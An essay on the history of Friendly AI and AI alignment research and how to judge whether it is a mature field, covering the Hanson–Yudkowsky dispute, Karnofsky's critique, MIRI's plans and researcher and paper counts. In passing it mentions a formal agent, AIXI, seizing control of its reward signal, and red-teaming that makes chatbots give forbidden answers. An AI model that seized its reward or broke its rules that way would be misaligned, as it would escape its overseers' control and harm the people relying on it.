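# Whether Friendly AI research became a field with recognised experts, and how to judge a young field's maturity

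## Friendly AI, AI alignment and what is meant by a research field

In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, gave the name Friendly AI to advanced artificial intelligence that acts for people's benefit, and to the study of how to build it. Most researchers now call the subject AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Alignment is part of AI safety, the wider effort to prevent harm from AI systems.

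In the 2000s only a handful of people worked on Friendly AI, but they called it a field and held that eminent computer scientists who had not studied its questions were not experts on those questions. People have argued about both claims ever since, even as the subject gained laboratories, public funding and a journal. Some of the disagreement is about definitions, because "Friendly AI" had several meanings from the start, and "field" and "expert" also have more than one.

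### The meanings of "Friendly AI"

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, defined Friendly AI as "the production of human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition concerns behaviour, and Yudkowsky wrote that he did not mean to imply any particular internal mechanism for producing it, such as a copy of the human instinct for friendship. He ruled out methods that worked only while the AI was unintelligent or believed something false, because the AI might quickly improve far beyond the human level and these methods would eventually fail. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such a system by force.

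In the glossary he gave "Friendly AI" three senses: a field of study covering many possible design methods; an AI designed to be Friendly, which in that document meant one with the features he described there; and any AI that happened to be Friendly at the moment. So he was already calling it a field in 2001, before many people worked in it.

Most of the document is about the design. Its central idea, which Yudkowsky called external reference semantics, is that an AI should treat its final goals as hypotheses about something outside itself, labelled "Friendliness", and treat what its programmers tell it as evidence about that thing. Corrections then give the AI useful information, so it has a reason of its own to accept them. It would have no such reason if its goals were correct by definition. A person could share the goal of Friendly AI and still reject this design.

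Eleven years later the two were still not clearly separated. Chris Hallquist's post on the discussion site LessWrong, *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"* (2012), collected the definitions then in use. The Singularity Institute, the non-profit where Yudkowsky worked, defined a Friendly AI on its website as one whose actions are on the whole beneficial to humanity. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom had written of AI systems "designed to be of low risk". Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had written of an AI with "a stable, desirable utility function", a utility function being a rule that scores every outcome by how much the system prefers it. The first two definitions cover any AI that turns out well for people. The last describes a particular design programme, which is to work out what humans value, write it down as a utility function, and build a machine that maximises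 it and never departs from it.

Hallquist worried that people would switch from one sense to the other without noticing, and so accept the design programme as the right approach without an argument for it. He gave the example of Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, who had reasoned that anyone able to design a friendly "Oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, could probably design a friendly AI of any kind. This follows if "friendly" means having the right utility function, but not if it means low-risk, since confinement might be all that makes the Oracle safe. Armstrong replied under the post that they had meant having the right utility function.

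Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute at the time, had also said that Friendly AI "may be incoherent and impossible", which is an odd claim if the term just means AI that benefits people. He explained in the comments that the only way to get a beneficial superintelligence might be to work out what humanity's combined values would become on reflection, and that nobody might ever be able to make sense of that idea. Hallquist's complaint applies to this reply too, because the broad goal would be impossible only if the narrow programme were the only way to reach it.

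The ambiguity bears on whether Friendly AI was a field, because the two senses include different people. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, found a 2002 essay in which the AI researcher Ben Goertzel called Friendly AI "one particular approach" to giving machines morality, and offered a different approach with roughly the same aim. Goertzel was working in the same field as Yudkowsky if the term is used broadly, but was an outsider who disagreed with the field if it is used narrowly.

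### From the Singularity Institute to AI alignment

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry. Burden and colleagues (2023) write in their history of the subject, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, that the Institute first meant to build safe advanced AI itself and only later turned to the dangers of advanced AI. They could not establish exactly when this change happened.

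The Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. It had just handed its conference, the Singularity Summit, to a separate organisation, Singularity University, and had agreed to change its own name so that people would not confuse the two. Academic standing mattered more in choosing the new name. MIRI (2013) told its supporters that researchers it had consulted could feel awkward working somewhere with a name that sounded narrow or "partisan", and it cited the bland names of university laboratories as the model to follow. It also said that it would now do only research.

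The subject was still tiny. In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) named only MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, as the institutes working most directly on the problem. They used "Friendly AI" in roughly its narrow sense, to mean an AI with human values encoded in its utility function.

MIRI replaced "Friendly AI" with "aligned AI" in drafts of its research agenda between 23 October and 20 November 2014, according to a participant writing for MIRI in the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*. The origin of the new term is less certain. The same participant recalled that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had suggested it to MIRI that year. But when someone else in the thread later asked Russell, he said he had not coined it. Russell's own phrase was "the value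 alignment problem". MIRI left out "value" so that readers would not think the whole job was teaching an AI human values.

The word "alignment" took some years to spread. A chronology by the researcher who writes as davidad, in the thread *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, begins with Russell's essay of November 2014 and Yudkowsky's adoption of the term in 2015. It continues to 2018, when a newsletter and then a website, the Alignment Forum, used the term in their names. Wikipedia's editors adopted it in 2020.

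By then the people doing the work had changed too. After 2012, deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, came to dominate AI research. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and attracted talent and money. Burden and colleagues date a new era from about this point, when work that had been almost entirely theoretical began to include experiments on real systems. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, in 2021 Dario and Daniela Amodei and others who had left OpenAI started the AI company Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, also from OpenAI, started the Alignment Research Center.

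Governments became involved later. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a funding programme, in July 2025 with a little over £15 million. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the total has since reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the first 60 grants drew more than 800 applications. In 2026 *The Alignment Journal* began inviting submissions.

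The ambiguity remained after the name changed. In 2026, two people who work on AI safety started a quarrel with a forum post, *PSA*, which said that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent AI. They could list only a few groups. One researcher replied that a few hundred people do direct alignment work if you include efforts to supervise, understand and correct current models and their near successors. Both sides counted correctly but drew the field's boundary in different places, much as Goertzel and Yudkowsky had.

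### Fields, disciplines and experts

A research field is a group of researchers who share a subject, read and judge one another's work, and train successors. In sleep research, for example, neurologists, psychologists and lung physicians referee each other's papers and supervise each other's students, though few of them took a degree in sleep research.

A discipline is a field, such as chemistry, that universities teach and certify under its own name, with departments, degrees and permanent posts. A researcher normally has one discipline and may work in several fields. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who have grants from the Alignment Project, are professors of economics who want to apply the theory of incentives to the control of AI. They can join the field of alignment without leaving economics. Burden and colleagues describe the subject as having matured into a "rigorous,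 academic discipline", but their evidence is mostly about the rigour: formal tools from decision theory in the 2000s and experiments afterwards. This evidence makes a better case for calling the subject a field than for calling it a discipline in this sense.

An expert is a person whose judgement on a subject is more reliable than that of an able outsider. Someone who has gathered mushrooms for forty years and can tell a death cap from a harmless lookalike is an expert, even if they have no certificate and others don't recognise their expertise.

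A body of experts needs recognition as well as expertise. Pharmacists, for example, know more than other educated people about which drugs are dangerous together, and even strangers know to ask them. Recognition makes expertise useful to people who cannot check it for themselves, but it is also easier to fake than expertise.

### Three questions in one dispute

People who argue over whether alignment is "a real field" are usually arguing about three questions at once. The first is whether the field exists as a social group. The second is whether it is mature as a body of knowledge, with shared methods and results that later work builds on. The third is whether its members have expertise, so that they judge the field's questions better than a clever outsider would.

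A field can exist as a social group without having a body of knowledge. Astrologers, for example, have schools, textbooks, conferences and centuries of tradition, and they read one another and train successors. But they have no body of knowledge about how the planets shape people's lives, and an astrologer's forecast of someone's year is no better than a guess.

Gregor Mendel is the opposite case. In 1866 he published a correct account of how pea plants pass on their traits, but almost nobody took it up until 1900, sixteen years after his death. He had knowledge and expertise but no community of geneticists to share or recognise them. Anyone who judged his work in 1880 by the number of people pursuing it would have underestimated it.

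Knowledge and expertise also don't always go together. Medieval masons built cathedrals that still stand, without anything like a modern theory of structures. Seismologists have a mature science of earthquakes, but they can do little more than quote long-run odds when asked which day the next large one will strike a given city. Expertise is specific to a question, and a person who lacks it on one question can have plenty on related ones. Early Friendly AI researchers relied on this point when they set aside the opinions of famous computer scientists. It applies equally to those researchers, since a person can think about a question for years without becoming able to answer it.

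Confusing these questions leads to bad arguments on every side. Grants and a journal show that a group exists, but they are little evidence that its members are right. Deep disagreement over methods suggests an immature body of knowledge, but people who disagree can still be a community, often a close one. The author note in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, is a small example of the confusion. It describes Yudkowsky as "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI", in a book published by his employer, MIRI. Even if one accepts the ranking, it only places him within a very small group and doesn't show how reliable anyone in that group was.

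### The main positions

Yudkowsky and his early colleagues held that the few people who had worked seriously on Friendly AI made up its field, and that eminence in computer science gave nobody authority over it. Others, including Burden and colleagues, think it has since become a proper academic subject. Many of its own members call it "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that they have not yet agreed on a model for their work, and the forum post *Disagreements about Alignment* notes that the term is used often. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers and concluded that AI safety research extends the older engineering of safe technology, which would make alignment a branch of a field that already had experts. Some researchers grant that making today's models behave takes real skill, but doubt that this skill will carry over to the superhuman systems Yudkowsky was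 writing about in 2001.

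## The claim that a few people can form a field of their own

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had already debated Yudkowsky, mostly in a long series of blog posts, about how quickly AI might overtake people. In late 2009, Hanson asked on LessWrong why most academic experts in the fields that overlap Friendly AI still disagreed with Yudkowsky's main claims after considering his main arguments. In the comments, Yudkowsky questioned whether those experts had considered the arguments at all, and said that the eminent scientists in question came from outside his field.

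### Hanson's question and the AAAI panel

The overlapping fields Hanson had in mind were AI and the economics of long-run growth. His evidence was an informal sample of academics he had talked to privately, and he didn't want to name them on that basis. He granted that they understood the details to varying degrees, but pointed out that Yudkowsky could set the standard for "understanding" high enough to get whatever number he liked. Yudkowsky replied that his standard was high. He knew of no academics other than Hanson, Bostrom and Bostrom's colleagues who had even tried to consider the arguments, and he said Bostrom didn't particularly disagree with him. He felt little need to explain why people who had not read the arguments disagreed.

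In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main learned society for AI research, gave them a public example to argue over by convening a panel on long-term concerns about AI. The panel included Margaret Boden, Tom Dietterich and Barbara Grosz, all leading researchers. In *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009), the chairs, Horvitz and Selman, reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. The panel also doubted that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. It suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists felt comfortable.

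The interim report hardly explains why panelists thought an "intelligence explosion" unlikely. The closest it comes to a reason is a remark that AI had made "relatively graceful" progress, at a pace that AI scientists themselves found somewhat disappointing. Some panelists also wanted more research to define the term, so it is hard to know exactly what the others thought unlikely.

Yudkowsky noticed that the report listed no arguments. He guessed that the panelists had stated a few snap judgements to each other and moved on. He called them "eminent scientists from outside the field that I work in". He had no particular reason to distrust them, and he spoke well of Eric Horvitz, the main name he recognised. But he wanted to see their reasons and would not change his mind because of their reputations alone.

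He was right about the report but only guessing about the panel. Horvitz and Selman describe several months of discussion by email and phone, a review of earlier writing on the intelligence explosion, and then a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2009. That doesn't prove anyone worked through the arguments carefully, but "snap judgement" is an odd description of that process.

Hanson answered that Yudkowsky had done little to earn an explanation from the panelists. Hanson said he had not written up his key arguments in a compact, standard form and sent them to journals, had not asked any of the panelists why they disagreed, and would listen to Horvitz only if Horvitz came to him. To Hanson this looked like a contest over status, in which each side waited for the other to make the first move. Yudkowsky said that senior AI researchers would ignore him unless he made a huge effort,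 and probably even then. If Horvitz came to him with questions, Yudkowsky would give him a book chapter and then put the old blog posts in order for him. Another reader objected that no academic would read all that when a published paper could serve instead.

Hanson then attacked the idea of a separate field. He wrote that world-class AI researchers almost surely knew something about the future of AI that Yudkowsky did not, and that it was "hubris of the first order" to declare that topic one's own field and put them outside it. Yudkowsky replied that Daphne Koller, a leading computer scientist, almost certainly knew more than he did about the future of object-oriented Bayes nets, a technique for reasoning under uncertainty, but he didn't see what followed from that. Hanson answered that the experts had given such ideas as much attention as they thought the ideas deserved, and that this was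 also a judgement. Yudkowsky said they had not judged his arguments, because they had no idea he existed.

Finally, Hanson suggested that Yudkowsky describe the dispute as it would look to an intelligent stranger who knew only each side's credentials, how long each had worked on the topic and how far each had engaged with the other. If the stranger would be much less confident in Yudkowsky's conclusions than Yudkowsky was, Yudkowsky must believe that his arguments were much better than they looked from outside. He would then have to explain why the usual signs of a good argument were missing.

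### The case for a separate field

Yudkowsky made his case in scattered comments, and it is stronger when put together. It starts from the fact that expertise is specific to a question. Someone who builds excellent planning algorithms has learned which algorithms plan well. That work doesn't teach them whether a machine much more intelligent than people would keep the goals its designers gave it. Answering that question draws on decision theory and moral philosophy, which few AI researchers study. Eminence in a neighbouring subject is some evidence of general ability, but it doesn't replace work on the question itself.

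An opinion's value as evidence depends on whether it would change with the facts. Suppose computer scientists dismiss the intelligence explosion because it sounds like science fiction. They would then dismiss it whether or not the danger was real. If 95% of them would dismiss a false alarm and 95% would also dismiss a true one, their dismissal is not evidence either way, however many of them there are. Now suppose they look carefully, and 95% would dismiss a false alarm but only 20% a true one. Each independent dismissal then multiplies the odds that the alarm is false by nearly five. These invented numbers illustrate why Yudkowsky cared so much about whether anyone had done the analysis. He compared the experts to Lord Kelvin, who by his account rejected flying machines because they seemed absurd, while the Wright brothers were using mathematics. He admitted that the contrast was less sharp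 in his own case. He also thought academics had every incentive to dismiss a topic that sounded silly and no incentive to get it right.

If a new subject needed the approval of experts in the old ones, few new subjects would start, and Mendel would not have counted as an expert on heredity. In a later thread, *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, someone speaking for MIRI argued that nobody else at the time seemed to be doing similar work or to care enough to start. The work also probably had to be done in sequence, so waiting for others would lose time that nobody could make up.

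Yudkowsky was willing to listen to people outside the group, whether or not they had credentials. The philosopher David Chalmers came to the Singularity Summit as an outsider and analysed the argument piece by piece. Yudkowsky said that Chalmers would have earned a serious reply if he had reached different conclusions about the parts he analysed.

### The closed-group objection

People who are badly wrong can say all of this too. In the 1860s Charles Piazzi Smyth, the Astronomer Royal for Scotland, became convinced that the dimensions of the Great Pyramid contained a divinely inspired system of measures. He and his followers spent years studying those dimensions. Most of the scholars who scoffed had not studied them, and many scoffed because the idea sounded ridiculous. Smyth's followers could truthfully have called these scholars eminent people from outside the field. But the theory was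 still worthless, as the archaeologist Flinders Petrie found when he measured the pyramid accurately.

A group like this also produces its own consensus. People who find the first few essays unconvincing rarely read the next thousand pages, so most of those who have read everything liked what they read. If only they count as qualified judges, the judges will nearly all agree, even if the essays are wrong. This makes Hanson's remark about the height of the bar a substantive objection. Yudkowsky could honestly say that hardly any informed person disagreed with him, but this was partly a result of how he decided who was informed.

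His argument shows that the panel's rank could not settle the matter. If the panelists had not examined the arguments, their scepticism was weak evidence, and a reader of the interim report could not tell whether they had. But discounting the panel's opinion does not make Yudkowsky's more reliable, so the reader cannot rely on either. Yudkowsky himself gave a good reason for caution when he wrote that people in his field talk complete nonsense by default, and that he had spent his own first years doing so.

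To get further, the insiders needed something to show people who did not already agree with them, such as a result outsiders could check or a problem stated clearly enough for outsiders to work on.

### A problem without tasks

In 2010 a LessWrong contributor criticised Friendly AI using a borrowed distinction between tasks and problems. Making a sandwich is a task if you have bread, a knife and the knowledge of how to do it, and a problem if you lack any of these. He could see how researchers might break the building of a general AI into tasks, by approximating known mathematical models of an ideal learner, but he could not see even the outline of such a plan for making the AI friendly. He thought Yudkowsky's idea of a Friendly AI was about as worked out, relative to the size of the job, as Freeman Dyson's idea of enclosing a star in a shell of solar collectors.

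The replies made things look worse. One participant in the Singularity Institute's visiting fellows programme said that people there had lists of hundreds of possible subproblems but were not publishing them yet, partly for public relations and partly because they had not decided what security precautions were sensible. When another reader reacted with disbelief, he explained that the lists were half-finished brainstorming and that nobody was making a special effort to hide them. A former visiting fellow recalled that when he urged people to do this sort of work, the usual response was that they should leave all thinking about Friendliness to Yudkowsky.

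It is hard to call Friendly AI research a field when its trainees thought the central problem belonged to one man. That division of labour may have been sensible for a very small organisation, but then the work is better described as that organisation's project than as a field.

### Karnofsky's critique

Holden Karnofsky was a harder critic to dismiss than the AAAI panel because he had read the relevant material. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that people kept asking to look at the Singularity Institute. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported the Institute, told him that Moshe Looks, who led work on general AI at Google, had urged AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky. So the Institute had at least one admirer with relevant credentials. On research, Tallinn said he would like more tools that made it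 safer to develop general AI.

A year later, Karnofsky (2012) explained in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute. He had long avoided debating the substance because he assumed others were better qualified, and supporters had dismissed his objections as a layman's misunderstandings. By then he had read most of Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rationality, as well as the debate with Hanson, and had talked to many people on both sides. He no longer accepted that his objections came from ignorance.

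He had three objections. The first was that an AI built to maximise a "Friendly" utility function would be extremely dangerous, because any small error in the function, or in the AI's model of the world, could be catastrophic and nobody could test the theory first. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent people, with the most relevant experience, had checked the design. The second was that the Institute ignored the difference between an agent, which acts, and a tool, which works out the best action and only displays it, as Google Maps does with a route. The third was that the Institute's picture of the future was so specific that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would probably be irrelevant.

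Karnofsky also asked whether these people were experts. He found no relevant qualifications or achievements, few impressive endorsements, and little effort to create feedback that would expose their mistakes. He wrote that enjoyable essays about rationality didn't prove their author was rational, just as good essays about basketball wouldn't prove their author could play. He suggested that the Institute seek endorsements from impressive people, or invent something harmless that outsiders could recognise as an achievement.

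Muehlhauser largely agreed. After reading a draft, he said that the complaints were either correct, especially about the organisation's past competence, or mistaken but not yet answered in clear writing. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he added that when he took over and phoned the Institute's advisers, most of them told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. One reader inferred that since the Institute had ignored basic, well-understood knowledge about running a non-profit, perhaps it disagreed with mainstream AI researchers because it had ignored basic knowledge in their field too. The inference is weaker than it sounds, since plenty of good scientists are terrible administrators, but it does hurt the credibility of a group whose main claim to authority is that it reasons unusually well.

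Yudkowsky's best defence of the specialist came in his answer to the point about tools. He argued that "just show people the plan" sounds safe in English, but someone has to write the mathematics. A program that searches for plans and chooses how to explain them to a user can go wrong in many of the same ways as an agent, and it takes training to see how. He described a Friendly AI specialist as someone who reads the equations for AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal agent, and sees that the agent would try to seize control of its own reward signal. He said he was not arguing from authority, only that the world had room for people who did this full time.

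The discussion that followed is some of the better evidence that Yudkowsky had a skill. Karnofsky sketched a way to use a version of AIXI as a tool. Yudkowsky pointed out that AIXI predicts only its own future inputs, using a vast mixture of programs whose parts nobody knows how to interpret, so nobody could simply ask it how a plan would affect the outside world. Karnofsky replied that ordinary software copes with similar difficulties all the time. Yudkowsky understood the equation better than an able outsider did, but that didn't settle their disagreement about whether future AI would be more like AIXI or more like Google Maps.

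In his account of how others had recognised this skill, he wrote that Hutter, after talking to people from the Institute, realised that AIXI would kill its users and take over its reward button. A commenter later reported that Hutter denied ever saying this.

### The plan for a small team

On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky met Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky to discuss strategy. Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, who had read a draft of Karnofsky's critique, also took part. MIRI (2014) published the transcript. Yudkowsky said that civilisation was not dealing with the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He said he had never had much hope of handing a set of results to some unconcerned AI project decades later. Twelve years after *Creating Friendly AI*, his next step was to write down a number of open problems in Friendly AI, perhaps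 on Facebook at first.

The visitors challenged the specialists. Steinhardt disagreed that AI researchers widely accepted reflection, a system's reasoning about itself, as an important problem. He also doubted that mathematicians had the best mix of skills for the work, or that designers had to build in safety from the ground up. Amodei asked why an AI should be dangerous just because one of its parts, such as a vision system, had learned from data in a way nobody fully understood. Yudkowsky said he could accept such a part if it only supplied information, but became nervous when a learned part chose actions or changed the system itself. The people in the room were already exchanging technical objections and answers as members of a field do, though Karnofsky had opened the meeting by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told each other that MIRI's strategy was bad.

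However, MIRI's plan did not depend on having a field. In the thread about its chances of success, its representative defined success as building a Friendly AI. Shulman had explained that a small team should do this because it could hold itself to very high standards of proof and abandon a design that it could not show to be safe. Wei Dai, who had worked on decision theory independently of Yudkowsky, quoted Shulman's explanation at the start of his post *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame* (2013).

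Dai thought the team might not know when to stop. Designing a Friendly AI would mean solving philosophical problems, and philosophers have fully solved almost none of their important ones. In *Outside View(s) and MIRI's FAI Endgame*, he told Yudkowsky he was afraid that the team would "solve them incorrectly while thinking that you've solved them correctly", not that it would fail and waste its donors' money. He had already examined Yudkowsky's supposed solution to metaethics, the question of what moral claims mean and what makes them true, and found it unsatisfactory.

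Yudkowsky replied that philosophers who could not agree about free will were not in his reference class, meaning that he could infer little about his own chances from their failures. They thought and worked so differently that they seemed to him "entirely different sorts of creatures". He made an exception for Gary Drescher, who had solved the problem of free will the same way he had. This repeats the 2009 argument with philosophers in place of computer scientists, but it is less convincing here because membership of the reference class now seemed to depend partly on having reached the same answer. Dai asked whether he himself belonged to it, since he had independently arrived at some of the same ideas about decision theory. He also mentioned the people who first developed utilitarianism and Bayesian decision theory, who had not noticed the problems that others later found in those theories.

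Dai's case had a gap too. Another participant asked him to name one hard philosophical problem that people would have to solve before human-level AI arrived. Dai said he couldn't, because the answer depended on the AI's design. The participant saw no reason to think every design would require solving such a problem, and thought people might build machines that left humans in control while they kept thinking about the philosophy. So people who agreed that the danger was real disagreed about what kind of problem it was, and a small team would have had to bet on one answer.

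Years later, Dai still cited the plan for a small team, "potentially just 1 philosopher", as an example of how bad people are at strategy, including those at MIRI. He said that if Open Philanthropy, a large funder that grew out of GiveWell, had given MIRI more in 2016, it would have been paying for an attempt to carry out the plan. Others doubted that MIRI still intended this in 2016. Dai relied on the earlier stated plan, the lack of any clear retraction and what a former employee had told him, but he accepted that by then MIRI was moving towards a more limited kind of AI. One critic answered that the plan would at least fail safely, because its first step was to solve the theory, and a team that never finished the theory would never build the machine. This is a fair defence of the plan's safety if the team could tell whether the theory was finished, but Dai doubted that it could.

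### What the outsiders turned out to think

Yudkowsky's guess about the outsiders held up better than his plan. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) describes fairly extensive attempts to find good arguments against preparing for the risks, including approaching senior computer scientists and attending a conference on the subject. GiveWell's staff found the arguments "largely unconvincing" and agreed with Stuart Russell that many critics did not engage with the best case for concern. For example, some critics discussed conscious machines driven by negative emotions, when the worry was about a machine faithfully pursuing a badly specified goal.

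GiveWell was not a fully detached judge, since Muehlhauser had joined its staff by then and it drew on Amodei and Steinhardt as scientific advisers. But it had been willing to turn the Institute down three years earlier. In 2015 many prominent AI researchers signed an open letter calling for work on making AI "robust and beneficial", but GiveWell was unsure whether they meant to endorse research on losing control of advanced AI. If they did, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they had signed without thinking about it, then people well placed to examine the question were still not doing so, much as Yudkowsky had supposed in 2009.

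AAAI returned to the subject in March 2025 with a report on the future of AI research. AIhub's *AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research* (2025) presents Russell, Holger Hoos and Horvitz discussing the report's chapter on artificial general intelligence. Horvitz's earlier panel had wanted to reassure the public.

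## The case that alignment research is an established field

When the AAAI panel met in 2009, very few people worked full-time on Friendly AI. People who call alignment an established field today mostly point to its growth since then. Hundreds of researchers now have paid jobs in AI safety, the leading machine-learning conferences accept hundreds of safety papers, and alignment has its own funders, fellowships and journal. This is strong evidence that the field exists as a social group. It is harder to say how big the group is and whether it is still the group Yudkowsky was talking about.

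### How many people work on it

In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 people worked on technical AI safety research and about 100 on non-technical work such as policy and governance. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) gives updated figures of about 600 and 500. He counted full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their week on safety count as one.

He used Google and an AI research tool to find organisations, then visited their websites. He estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each one from its team page, LinkedIn and published research, and described the result as an intuitive guess. His technical list has 70 organisations with 629 FTEs, or 67 with 604 after removing three that had closed. The largest entry is the UK's AI Security Institute with 50, followed by Anthropic with 40, and more than half of the active organisations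 have five people or fewer. About 130 of the 604 work in university groups, including that of Jacob Steinhardt, who had questioned MIRI's strategy in 2013 as a doctoral student.

McAleese also fitted a curve to the data since 2010 and estimated that technical FTEs grew 21% a year. At that rate, the 604 FTEs in September 2025 would have grown to about 730 by September 2026.

The growth rate is less certain than the total. McAleese's curve gives each organisation its 2025 size in every year since its founding, so it shows Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it started. A reader who remembered the field in 2015 thought the curve's figure for that year, about 50, was too high, and would have guessed 30 at most. McAleese agreed. Overstating the early numbers makes the growth look slower than it was.

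His own table shows roughly how large the error is. Organisations founded in 2023 or later account for 243 of the 604 FTEs. Without them, and with the three groups that have since closed added back, his method gives 386 FTEs for 2022, compared with the estimate of about 300 he made at the time. Growth to 604 is 16% a year from 386 and 26% a year from 300. The higher rate is probably an overestimate, since his 2022 list was shorter and he will have missed people. Either way, the number of technical researchers grew by more than half in three years.

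Readers also thought McAleese had undercounted the big laboratories. He had 30 FTEs for Google DeepMind, but one commenter believed its safety team had more than 40. McAleese said he had relied on the laboratories' published agendas and papers and counted only teams that work full-time on safety or interpretability (research on what happens inside neural networks). He accepted that this could leave out many people who work on safety part of the time. His figure for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also looks low. In August 2026, AISI's *The Alignment Project* page mentioned more than 100 technical recruits, twice his figure, though some will have joined after he counted and not all of them work on alignment.

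Another reader tried to estimate the whole undercount. In 2022 McAleese estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but by 2025 he had raised that figure to more than 100. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps discovering people who have been around for years, he is presumably missing some now, and suggested that the true number was 50 to 100% higher. That would mean 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs in 2025, and roughly 1,100 to 1,460 a year later at 21% growth. But part of the revision comes from counting every organisation at its full present size in 2016, which raises the figure for that year even if he hasn't discovered anyone new.

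In the discussion under the EA Forum copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, an academic who works on technical safety pointed out that McAleese was really measuring "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". Many university researchers work on safety more or less full-time without calling themselves safety researchers or belonging to such an organisation, and the technical list has only one Chinese group, at Peking University. McAleese accepted this. He had said earlier, in the thread *What happened to the only 400 people work in AI safety*, that he suspected academic safety work was growing faster than the new organisations.

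The non-technical total, by contrast, is probably too high. It includes 25 FTEs at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there said that perhaps a quarter of the centre's work concerned the risks in question. In 2022, after similar complaints, McAleese had cut his count for the centre to about four people. The jump from 100 to 500 is therefore partly due to a change in whom he counted, so it doesn't show a real fivefold increase.

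Nobody seems to have repeated McAleese's count since. The closest thing to a newer figure comes from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026) that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. A large airliner holds 300 or 400 passengers, well below McAleese's total, but Olson's rough estimate was about how AI companies staff safety compared with the work of making their systems more powerful. A reasonable guess for late 2026 is about a thousand people doing technical safety research as their main job, though it could be wrong by several hundred.

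The count shows that alignment research no longer depends on one organisation. In 2010, the closure of the Singularity Institute would have removed much of the field. By McAleese's table, MIRI stopped its technical research in 2024, and the totals barely changed. The count is otherwise less conclusive than it seems, because a thousand people are plenty for a research field, and so are two hundred. When a commenter compared the field with others, McAleese replied with two extremes: the Apollo programme, at about 400,000 full-time equivalents, and the law of universal gravitation, at one.

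### What the conferences accept

Papers leave a public record, while headcounts rely on guesses about how people spend their working time. The most important machine learning papers appear at conferences, chiefly ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. In 2026 a group of researchers examined all 55,794 papers these three had accepted since 2019.

A language model used each paper's title and abstract to put it into one of four classes: AI safety (misalignment and the risks of the most advanced models); truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It classed 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total, as AI safety. It then sorted these into 17 kinds and scored how central safety was to each paper.

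| Year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The rise in share matters more than the rise in the number of papers, because the conferences grew more than fourfold. The jump between 2023 and 2024 came just after ChatGPT made language models the main subject of machine learning.

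That timing suggests caution, because the 8.3% includes a good deal of work that Yudkowsky would not have recognised as his subject. Red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and safeguards against misuse together make up 485 of the safety papers. There was little need for either in 2019, when no chatbot with rules to break had many users. A researcher who finds a new way to make a chatbot give forbidden answers may have no interest in whether a superintelligent system would keep its goals. The team wanted to score each paper's relevance to catastrophic risk, but found that language models judged this poorly and that people disagreed about it too.

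The classifier could also have counted too many papers as safety research. It used only titles and abstracts, where authors have some reason to mention safety if reviewers like it. The line between "safety" and "truthfulness" is also blurry, since a model that states a falsehood may be mistaken or deceptive, and an abstract doesn't always make clear which the paper is about. But the count also left some research out. The team looked only at papers accepted for the main conferences, so they missed workshop papers, preprints, technical reports and blog posts, where alignment researchers publish much of their work. Alignment preprints and Alignment Forum posts together grew from fewer than 20 in 2017 to more than 400 in 2022, when the three conferences accepted 48 safety papers.

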